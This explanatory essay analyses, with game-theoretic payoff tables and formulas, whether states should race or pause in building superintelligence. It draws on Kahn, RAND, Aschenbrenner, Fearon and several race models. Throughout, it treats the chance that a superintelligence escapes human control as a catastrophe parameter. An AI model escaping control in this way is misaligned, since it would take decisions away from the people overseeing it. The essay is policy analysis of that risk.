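The most extreme version of an automatic threat is the doomsday machine, which Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. A computer connected to bombs powerful enough to destroy the Earth would set them off if the enemy attacked, and nobody could stop it. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn invented the device to mock the orthodox view that any nuclear war would be total, instant and unstoppable, but he thought it was technically possible. In a book excerpt published by WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, his former colleague Daniel Ellsberg recalls Kahn claiming that such a device would be fairly cheap and could be ready within ten years.

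Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, a think tank he helped to found. The doomsday machine does well on most of these counts but can't be controlled. In a passage reproduced on QuoteWise's *Herman Kahn* page, he grants that it would give deterrence the best chance of working, but objects that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He thought even a version under human control would be unacceptable, because governments would not spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

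The earlier example can be extended to illustrate his objection about failure. There, an ordinary deterrent left a 1 percent chance of an attack that would cause a loss of 110, for an expected loss of 1.1. A doomsday machine might cut the chance of attack to 0.1 percent. But if the destruction of humanity counts as a loss of 100,000, the expected loss rises to 100, about 90 times that of the ordinary deterrent.

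The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that people often compare to Kahn's machine. It was first tested in 1984. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and journalists who interviewed them. The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but rejected it. Instead, if the leadership had activated Perimeter beforehand, communications had failed and sensors had detected nuclear explosions, a small crew in a protected bunker would decide whether to retaliate. If the crew went ahead, rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

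Perimeter differed from the doomsday machine because people made the final decision and because it would have launched ordinary nuclear weapons at an enemy. The WarfareSims blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which two Russian sources, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, say that its purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could wait, since Perimeter could still retaliate if the warning was true and the leader died.

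This flattering account comes from people on the Soviet side, but the system's secrecy partly supports it. A threat can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it, and the Western public learned about Perimeter only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Outsiders cannot confirm how much of the system is automatic today. On the available evidence, it is a poor example of a government building a machine to destroy the world.

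### Is extinction just a very large cost?

All these calculations treat extinction or nuclear war as a large but finite loss, which a big enough gain or a small enough probability can offset. One objection is that no gain could make up for the end of humanity. But giving extinction an infinitely negative value makes the calculation useless when every choice carries some risk of it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, if the Chinese system also fails 10 percent of the time, holding back still carries a 2 percent chance of extinction (10 percent of 20 percent), so both choices would be infinitely bad.

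A better version of the objection is that a government should first choose whatever makes extinction least likely, and consider other losses only to break a tie. In the example, it would hold back however much it feared foreign rule, because 2 percent is less than 10. But the same principle would require a country to surrender its independence to reduce the risk of extinction from 2 percent to 1.9 percent. Few people would accept that, and anyone who refuses is weighing extinction against other losses.

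The calculations also leave out most of the people in danger. If the United States builds superintelligence to avoid defeat, Brazilians and Nigerians share the risk of extinction but get little of the benefit. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. Even if Chinese domination were as bad for every American as death, a government that weighed all lives equally would put *d* at about 0.04, unless the domination also harmed other countries. That is far below the 0.44 needed to justify building, and counting future generations would lower *d* further.

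Kavka uses the term Extreme Kantianism for the view that it is wrong to deliberately impose serious risks on innocent people. He rejects this view as too one-sided. A person who drives dangerously fast to get someone to hospital risks killing a stranger, and most of us don't think that is always wrong. But the driver endangers a few people in an emergency, under traffic laws they had some say in. No comparable arrangement allows one government to accept a 10 percent risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else.

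Another objection is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough. An insurance company can rely on expected values because it has records of many similar cases and can survive its mistakes. A government in a nuclear crisis might estimate the risk at 1 percent when it is 4 percent. That error would reverse the decision in Schelling's kind of contest, and the government might discover it only by starting a war. With superintelligence, there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk.

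Kavka proposed that leaders who can rank their options by the likelihood of disaster, but can't estimate the probabilities precisely, should choose the option least likely to end in disaster. He used this principle to defend nuclear deterrence. When the principle is applied to AI, the result depends on what counts as a disaster. If only extinction counts, the United States in Katzke and Futerman's example should hold back, because the risk is 2 percent if it holds back and 10 percent if it builds. If foreign domination counts too, it should build, because the risk is still 10 percent if it builds but 20 percent if it holds back.

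## How dangerous must AI be before racing stops being rational?

A government that considers extinction extremely bad still has to decide how much risk of it to accept. Simple models of an AI race give an exact figure, which depends on how much the government values winning. The simplest case has two equally powerful states that agree on how dangerous superintelligence would be.

### Racing against a rival that pauses

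In the model mentioned earlier, where the race changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a stag hunt as the danger grows, each state chooses between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If either races, the first superintelligence escapes control with probability *p*, and both states get −*D*. Otherwise, the state that built it gets *W* and its rival gets −*W*. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

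Suppose one state knows that its rival will pause. Racing then brings it *W* with probability 1 − *p* and −*D* with probability *p*, so racing is worth

(1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *D*.

Pausing is worth 0. Racing therefore stops paying when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which happens when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

This break-even risk depends only on how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good victory is.

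| *D* divided by *W* | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent |
| 9 | 10 percent |
| 19 | 5 percent |
| 99 | 1 percent |

At a 5 percent risk, the formula gives a break-even ratio of 19, the same as in the earlier calculation about Yudkowsky and Soares's concession. A government with that ratio would change its policy if its advisers raised their estimate of the risk from 4 percent to 6 percent. Experts' estimates differ by far more than two percentage points.

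The ratio depends on what a government hopes superintelligence will do. A government that expects a richer economy and a stronger army could easily think extinction a hundred times as bad, since extinction would destroy both, along with everyone they serve. A leader who expects the winner to abolish ageing and shape the whole future of civilisation might choose a much lower ratio.

The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race. If the rival pauses, nobody can lose, so a government's fear of its rival's victory does not change the break-even risk, however strong that fear is. It matters only if the government thinks the rival might race. This is easy to miss because people who argue for racing usually talk about how terrible defeat would be.

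The table below shows State A's payoffs when *W* is 100 and *D* is 1,900, which makes the break-even risk 5 percent.

| | 2 percent risk | 10 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B pauses | 60 | −100 |
| A pauses, B races | −136 | −280 |
| Both race | −38 | −190 |

At a 2 percent risk, A does better by racing no matter what B does, so the two states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 10 percent, A should pause if B pauses (0 rather than −100) but race if B races (−190 rather than −280), so they are in a stag hunt. A treaty would therefore need penalties at 2 percent, but at 10 percent the states would only need to trust each other to pause.

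If losing is less bad than winning is good, there is also a level of risk below which a treaty to pause would benefit neither state. Suppose the loser gets −50 instead of −100. An even chance of 100 or −50 is worth 25 on average, so both states would rather race than both pause if the risk is below about 1.3 percent.

### Choosing how fast to go

In that model, a joint pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. In their RAND report, Abraham and colleagues instead assume that one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each government decides only whether to keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk.

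The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. Both are positive, because the second country can also use the technology once it spreads. The winner's advantage is the difference between *A* and *B*. If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which stands for the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

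If both keep to the baseline, each can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating alone pays only if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the increase in the country's chance of being first, multiplied by the winner's advantage. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, so the winner's advantage is 80. Suppose also that when its rival accelerates, the country has a 20 percent chance of being first if it keeps to the baseline and a 50 percent chance if it accelerates too. The left side is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. The next table shows one country's payoffs when the added danger is below that threshold and when it is above.

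| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When *c* is 10, each country accelerates no matter what the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. When *c* is 40, neither wants to be the only one to accelerate.

Because *c* is an expected loss, it can represent a small chance of an enormous one. If each country would lose 1,000 on this scale in a catastrophe, accelerating alone would stop being worthwhile once it raised the risk by more than 2.4 percentage points.

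Fear of losing does raise the threshold here. Somebody will develop AGI whatever happens, so a country that keeps to the baseline still has at least an even chance of coming second. If coming second were worth −100 instead of 20, which is worse than Abraham and colleagues allow for, the threshold would rise from 24 to 60. Whether fear of losing is a reason to race against a cautious rival therefore depends on whether caution prevents the system from being built or only slows everyone down.

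The RAND model also counts only the danger that haste adds. If AGI might escape control even when both countries developed it carefully, that risk would be part of every outcome, so it would cancel out of the comparison. The model can therefore help a government decide whether to hurry, but not whether anyone should build AGI.

### Choosing again every year

Governments can change their minds as the technology develops, so Abraham and colleagues add a version of the game with many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round and end the game. Until it does, both countries gain from ordinary improvements in AI, and how much they gain depends on the pace each has chosen.

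Caution can be the better choice in this version even when it would not be in a single round. Take the example in which *c* is 10 and a country gains 14 by accelerating alone, and suppose each country must keep to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect nine rounds of ordinary returns first. The baseline pace is then the better choice if it earns at least about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the baseline pace has to earn 14 more per round. The baseline pace might earn more if rushed products caused accidents and turned the public against AI. But accelerating could also be more profitable, and then the extra rounds would make caution harder to sustain.

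Each country could also promise to keep to the baseline as long as the other does, and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. Abraham and colleagues find that such a bargain can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the countries benefit more in the meantime when both are cautious than when both accelerate. It works only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

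The threat of punishment loses force as AGI gets closer, because a country that cheats can expect fewer rounds of it. In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, the threat fails completely. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, whatever happened earlier, so defecting in the round before can't be punished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive blocks this reasoning, but governments that came to believe it was a year or two away would have much less reason to keep an agreement to hold back.

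### Racing against a rival that races

In both models, racing is each state's best reply to a racing rival, however high the risk. A state that pauses while its rival races gives up its chance of winning and remains in danger, because the rival's system could destroy it too. When *W* is 100 and *D* is 1,900, a state facing a 50 percent risk of catastrophe expects −950 if it joins the race and −1,000 if it stays out. In the RAND example, accelerating against an accelerating rival is better by 24 whether *c* is 10 or 10,000, because the country incurs *c* either way.

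Mutual racing is therefore always a Nash equilibrium in these models. Two governments could agree that the race was more likely than not to kill everyone, and each could still rationally continue if the other did. Raising the risk makes possible a second equilibrium, in which both hold back, but it doesn't make governments that are already racing switch to it.

This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. In the build-or-pause model, only the first superintelligence matters, because the state that controls it can stop any later one from causing a catastrophe. In the RAND model, *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change.

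Racing can stop being rational when each system adds its own risk. Suppose both states finish their systems, each system has a separate 10 percent chance of escaping control, and a single escape would destroy both states. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent and each state's expected payoff is −361. A state that stays out while its rival races has an expected payoff of −280. A state that cared only about its own payoff should therefore pause even if its rival races. With these payoffs, that holds whenever each system's risk of escape is above about 5.3 percent.

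Whether to count the risk from the loser's system depends on how far ahead the winner would be. If the first superintelligence could immediately shut down every other project, the loser's system would never escape. If the two projects finished close together and neither could disable the other, the world would face the risk from both. A government that doubts that superintelligence would bring quick and total victory therefore has less reason to join a race that has already started.

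Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what. They think no government is in that position, because one state's choice affects what the other does. They also note that extinction might be much worse than a rival's domination. In the original models, that point doesn't help a state whose rival is already racing. It matters only if the state's restraint reduces the risk, either by removing a dangerous project or by making the rival less hasty.

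### How much would the winner gain?

The case for racing is strongest if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that it would. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 or 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. He puts the dead at 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis.

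Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to create a similar gap much faster. Billions of automated scientists might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He thinks such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if AI systems improved themselves quickly enough.

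A larger prize justifies a larger risk. If *D* stays at 1,900 and *W* rises from 100 to 400, the break-even risk against a pausing rival rises from 5 percent to about 17 percent. But much of Aschenbrenner's argument is about losing the race. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could use robot police and near-perfect lie detection to make their rule permanent. In the build-or-pause model, this danger is a reason to race only if China might race too. He expects China to race once it understands what is at stake, and he calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could secretly start a crash programme and pull ahead within months.

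Aschenbrenner also thinks that a large lead would make superintelligence safer. A state with a two-year lead could stop for six months to work on methods of control, while a state with a two-month lead could not. In this argument, racing reduces the danger if it produces a comfortable lead and increases it if it produces a close contest. A government has to decide whether to race before it knows which it will get. By his own account, American laboratories were so poorly protected in 2024 that China could steal their key algorithms, and such a theft would turn a comfortable lead into a close contest.

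Fearon, whose bargaining model explains how a shift in power can cause a preventive war, thinks the military prize is much smaller. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons transformed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and thousands more warheads, but it can't safely invade and hasn't been able to make the Kim government give up its weapons. A state with AGI would face the same difficulty unless it could destroy an enemy's whole nuclear force at once or stop nearly every weapon the enemy launched.

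Fearon considers both unlikely. To disarm a major nuclear power, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously, in an operation it could never test. If it had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. The defender could make the task harder by adding decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks.

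A perfect missile shield would not solve the problem either, because states can deliver bombs in other ways. Fearon suggests that a worried state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. He also points to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has been developing, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state has less to gain from winning the race and less to fear from losing it. Reducing *W* from 100 to 25 would lower the break-even risk from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. In the RAND example, raising the value of second place from 20 to 80 would lower the threshold from 24 to 6.

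But Fearon's argument covers only some of the benefits of winning. The winner might also gain faster economic growth and better medicine, which nuclear deterrence does not reduce. He accepts that AGI could help a state defeat a country without nuclear weapons, or help China disable American forces in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. He says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems acting on their own, so his essay is evidence about *W* but not about *p*.

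Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about whether greater intelligence could overcome the practical obstacles to a disarming strike. Fearon points to missing information, mechanical failures and the time it takes to build things, which a planner cannot overcome by intelligence alone. Aschenbrenner relies partly on inventions that nobody can yet describe. Fearon objects that if one may assume AGI can do anything physics allows, no defence is possible and policy discussion is pointless. He adds that racing for godlike powers would make little sense anyway, because no accountability system would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

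Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether any country could get far enough ahead. If AI improves gradually, the best system may have no decisive advantage over one that is only slightly worse. A country might need to be many stages ahead of its rivals, who could prevent that by stealing its model or sabotaging its data centres. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only level 5 would reliably stop the most determined attacks by well-resourced states.

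Even an enormous lead may not allow a country to impose its will. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the stronger side failed to achieve its political aims. His more extreme example is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose people have only stone-age technology but have violently resisted all attempts at contact. He admits that outsiders have little to gain there, so the example shows less about a contest that the stronger side badly wanted to win.

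Mateusz's more useful point is that an AI system might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to reliably give one country control over the others. If so, *p* could be high while *W* was low, and racing would be a poor bet even for a government that cared little about the rest of the world. A system dangerous enough to destroy everyone need not also be a great prize, though people on both sides of the debate often assume it must be.

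In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the strategist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of AGI, even if they are wrong. A government that believed Aschenbrenner would therefore accept a higher risk than one that believed Fearon.

A government can also try to make coming second less harmful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, instead of aiming either to win the race or to slow it down. In the RAND example, raising the value of second place from 20 to 60 would halve the gain from accelerating, from 24 to 12, even if the rival were already accelerating.

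Accelerating would still be the better reply to that rival, because the model leaves out what a country itself gives up to accelerate. Real programmes cost money and take engineers away from other work. If accelerating reduced a country's own payoff by 15, a gain of 24 would justify it but a gain of 12 would not. Resilience could therefore end a race that would continue under a greater shared danger, and a government could pursue it without its rival's agreement.

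### How much danger does racing add?

Estimates of *p* often cover only the chance that a superintelligence escapes control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a government should also count several other ways an AI race could end in catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A small group might use AGI to seize power, or a frightened rival might start a war to prevent that. Rapid change might break down one social system after another, and people might gradually hand over so much to machines that they could not regain control.

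Several small risks can add up to a large one. If each of these five dangers had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 9.6 percent. A government with a break-even risk of 5 percent would accept any one of them alone but not all five together. This calculation slightly overstates the case against racing, because a war that killed 100 million people would be less bad than extinction, so *D* should be smaller for it. But it shows why solving the technical problem of control would not by itself make racing safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the other four dangers remain even if every AI system does what its developers intend.

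Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the common argument that researchers need powerful AI systems to learn how to control them, so slowing development would slow safety research too. They reply that if AI development is twice as fast, researchers have only half as long with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests meant to reveal when a system has become too dangerous. Such tests achieve little if the race keeps the developer from stopping when a system fails.

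They illustrate their case with payoffs for one country. The figures are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the added danger | After doubting decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the danger makes a joint race worse, but the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma because racing alone is still the best outcome. If a country doubts that the winner would gain decisive power, racing alone is no better than joint restraint, so it has nothing to gain by racing when it trusts its rival to hold back. The two outcomes are only tied, however, and a slightly larger prize would bring the dilemma back.

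The table may understate their argument. A country that races alone can also lose control of its system or provoke a war, so the dangers they describe should lower its payoff too. If that payoff fell below 3, each country would prefer to hold back when the other did. Racing would still be the best response to a rival that races, because 1 is better than 0.

Some specialists question whether a faster race is more dangerous. In the same collection as Fearon's essay, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk of conflict comes from a long period before AGI in which states are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race might shorten that period and reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage argues in his contribution that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable.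 Kreps's argument is about war between states, so even if she is right, haste could still make loss of control more likely. Her argument also relies on openness, which is hard to maintain when each side is trying to stop the other from stealing its work.

The prize and the danger may also grow together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree with Katzke and Futerman that progress fast enough to give one country a huge lead would also make AI harder to control. Suppose such progress raised *W* from 100 to 400 and *p* from 4 percent to 20 percent. At the original figures, racing against a pausing rival would be worthwhile, since the risk is below the break-even level of 5 percent. After the change it would not be, because the break-even level would rise only to about 17 percent. Anyone who argues for racing because AI progress will be explosive therefore has to explain why the danger would not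 grow faster than the prize.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) studies a contest in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In Root's simplest model, the economy grows most if both cooperate, but both choose sabotage. He then adds the "wonder weapons" AGI might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation begin to appear only when he includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. His result for repeated play is less encouraging than that of Abraham and colleagues, who found that repetition can support caution if the benefits of being cautious are large enough in the meantime.

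When risk accumulates over a project, whether a government should proceed can depend on when it does the calculation. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and the prize comes only at the end. The total risk is about 9.6 percent, so a government with a break-even risk of 5 percent should not begin, as long as its rival is pausing. But if it begins and survives the first five stages, the remaining risk is only 4.9 percent, so by the same reasoning it should finish.

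## What if the rivals distrust each other, or one is ahead?

When an AI race is dangerous enough to be a stag hunt, a government does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. But it has to choose without knowing what the rival will do, and it may be well ahead or well behind.

### How much trust a pause requires

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman give payoffs for a race of this kind. Their table is a stag hunt only if the column player's number comes first in each cell, which reverses the usual order. Read that way, it gives each country these payoffs:

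| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a government thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*. Pausing is worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so pausing is better if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. A government could think its rival will probably race and still have good reason to pause, because compared with racing, it would lose only 1 by pausing if the rival raced and gain 8 if the rival paused.

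This result depends heavily on how much the government values a joint pause. If a joint pause is worth 3 instead of 10, the government should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 50 percent likely to pause too. If it is worth 2.1, that threshold rises to about 91 percent. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer joint restraint. The game would still be a stag hunt, but a state with a mild preference could pause only if it were almost sure its rival would pause too.

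A government also has to consider whether its rival trusts it. Suppose a joint pause is worth 3, and a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival will race no matter what. The remaining 60 percent chance that the rival is willing to pause would be enough to justify pausing if a willing rival always paused. But a willing rival may be afraid of pausing alone. If there is a one-in-four chance that this fear makes it race, the overall chance that the rival pauses falls to 45 percent, and the first government should race too. Two governments that both want to pause can therefore end up racing because each fears that the other won't pause.

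Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could establish trust just by showing each other that they are reliably rational. This seems too hopeful, since a rational state races if it expects its rival to race. A state can know that its rival is rational without knowing what the rival expects.

They are more persuasive about verification. A state that breaks a public promise to pause risks little more than its reputation, and they doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to national survival. Verification doesn't change the payoffs, but it lets each state see what the other is doing. A state then gains nothing by cheating, because its rival will notice and start racing too.

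Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a government needs to be 50 percent sure that its rival has paused but starts out only one-third sure. If inspectors who would find a secret project 80 percent of the time find nothing, the government should then be about 71 percent sure. If they would find a secret project only half the time, the government should be exactly 50 percent sure after they find nothing.

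### Why inspections are hard to agree on

If inspections work this well, we would expect arms control treaties to be more common. According to Katzke and Futerman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also make the state less safe by exposing its secrets. Inspectors who check that an army doesn't have one kind of weapon may learn which other weapons it has. Weak inspections don't convince the rival, and a state may prefer an arms race to thorough inspections.

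The payoffs above show how much exposure a state might accept. If a joint pause is worth 10 and a joint race is worth 1, inspections can reduce the pause's value to a state by up to 9 before it would rather race. If the pause is worth only 3, the limit is 2. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that states would accept a good deal of exposure to avoid it.

In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that the problem depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely a country's economy and armed forces use it. Outsiders can tell civilian nuclear power from military uses fairly easily, and its use is limited enough that inspectors can visit a reactor without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe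 argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because it is widely used and its civilian and military systems look almost the same. Inspectors might have to examine the algorithms, the training data and the plans for using them.

Katzke and Futerman apply the same theory to superintelligence and reach a more optimistic conclusion. They agree that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. But they expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which other countries can observe from a distance. No economy depends on superintelligence yet, because nobody has built it. A country could also protect its secrets by keeping its largest training centres separate from the computers that run its military AI.

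A large data centre looks the same from outside whether a company is using it to train its next commercial product or a superintelligence. A treaty could avoid this problem by restricting every project at the frontier of general-purpose AI, as Katzke and Futerman recommend. But countries would also give up some profitable products, which would make the joint pause less valuable and increase the trust it requires. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would also be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

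Vaynman and Volpe would instead make military AI easier to recognise. Their example is long-range missiles and space rockets, which the United States and the Soviet Union deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still stood above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to use separate hardware or carry markers that others could check. This could help limit AI weapons, but it wouldn't reveal whether a company was building superintelligence for commercial reasons.

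### When one country is ahead

Roussel and colleagues study a race in which one country may be more capable than the other. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet undergone peer review. The outcome of the race in their model depends on four things:

- The capability gap, Δ, measures how far ahead the leader is.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
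- The cost of losing control, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe would be if a safe victory is worth 1. In a winner-takes-all race, losing to a safe winner is worth 0.
- The uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck affects who finishes first.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance that a state causes a catastrophe if it races and finishes first. They chose this figure to cover catastrophes short of extinction as well.

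Pausing has an unusual meaning in this model. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence, but it takes every precaution, which makes it slower and removes the risk. If both states make the same choice, the leader finishes first with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)).

If only one state races, it gets a head start equal to 0.15 of extra capability.

If two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1 both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe victory. A state that races while its rival pauses has an 82 percent chance of finishing first, which gives it a 69.5 percent chance of a safe victory and a 12.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing therefore adds 19.5 percentage points to its chance of a safe victory and 12.3 points to the chance of catastrophe, which is worthwhile only if *C* is below 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6.

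Now suppose the rival is racing. If a state pauses, it has an 18.2 percent chance of a safe victory, and the chance of catastrophe is 12.3 percent. If it races too, these figures rise to 42.5 percent and 15 percent. Racing therefore adds 24.3 points to the chance of a safe victory and 2.7 points to the chance of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile as long as *C* is below about 8.9.

These two thresholds produce three of the outcomes that Roussel and colleagues describe. If *C* is below 1.6, each state should race regardless of what the other does, which they call Preemption. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each should do what it expects the other to do, a stag hunt that they call Trust. If *C* is above 8.9, both should pause even if they don't trust each other at all, which they call Safe Harmony.

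The fourth outcome, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead. The next table shows how many percentage points racing adds to each state's chance of a safe victory and to the chance of catastrophe. It compares two equal states with an unequal pair in which Δ is 0.2, which means the leader would finish first 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice.

| State | Rival's choice | Safe victory | Catastrophe | Racing pays if *C* is below |
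|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Pauses | +19.5 | +12.3 | 1.6 |
| Equal | Races | +24.3 | +2.7 | 8.9 |
| Leader | Pauses | −5.6 | +14.6 | Never |
| Leader | Races | +12.6 | +9.3 | 1.4 |
| Laggard | Pauses | +20.2 | +5.7 | 3.6 |
| Laggard | Races | +7.2 | +0.4 | 16.4 |

If *C* is 2, the leader should pause even if the laggard races. The leader would probably win anyway, so cutting corners would add a lot of danger for a fairly small gain. The laggard should race, because this raises its chance of finishing first from 12 percent to 38 percent. Its racing also adds less danger than the leader's would, since the laggard will probably still lose, in which case its unsafe system won't matter. This outcome is called Subversion, and with this gap it occurs when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

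A gap between the two states can therefore either help or hinder a pause. If *C* is 2, equal states could both pause if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.2 the laggard would race even if it were sure the leader had paused. If *C* is 5, equal states would still need trust, but states with a gap of 0.2 would not, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would then do best to pause too.

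Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 makes restraint easier, lowering the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the original thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a head start is worth less when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always succeeds.

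The model's definition of pausing matters even more. In the model's most hopeful result, a state may do best to pause even when its rival is racing, because the pausing state might still finish first, with a system that is certain to be safe. If pausing meant not building superintelligence at all, as under a ban, racing would again be the better reply to a racing rival however large *C* was, and Safe Harmony would disappear. The model is therefore better evidence that careful development can be in a state's interest than that a ban can be.

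### When information makes a race more dangerous

Roussel and colleagues built on *Racing to the Precipice*, in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) first modelled an AI race between developers who could trade safety for speed. In that model, developers could choose any level of safety, and the harm from a catastrophe could not exceed the benefit of a safe victory. According to Roussel and colleagues, Armstrong and his co-authors found that a catastrophe becomes more likely when developers know more about each other's progress.

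Knowing more about who is ahead could make a race more dangerous. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be far ahead of its rival, level with it or far behind. Cutting corners would raise its chance of winning by 45 percentage points if they were level, but would make no difference otherwise. If the developer doesn't know where it stands, cutting corners would gain it 15 points on average. If it considers the added danger as bad as losing 20 points, it will be careful, but it will cut corners if it learns that the two are level.

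The effect reverses if the developer cares less about the danger. Suppose it considers the danger only as bad as losing 10 points. It will cut corners if it doesn't know where it stands, but not if it learns that it is far ahead or far behind. Learning its position therefore makes it more careful two times out of three.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager returned to the role of information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Roussel and colleagues cite both papers to support the view that developers are most tempted to cut corners when they are almost level. If that is right, information is most dangerous when it reveals a close race and most helpful when it reveals a wide gap. This complicates the case for inspections, since inspectors who check whether a rival is complying may also learn how close it is to finishing.

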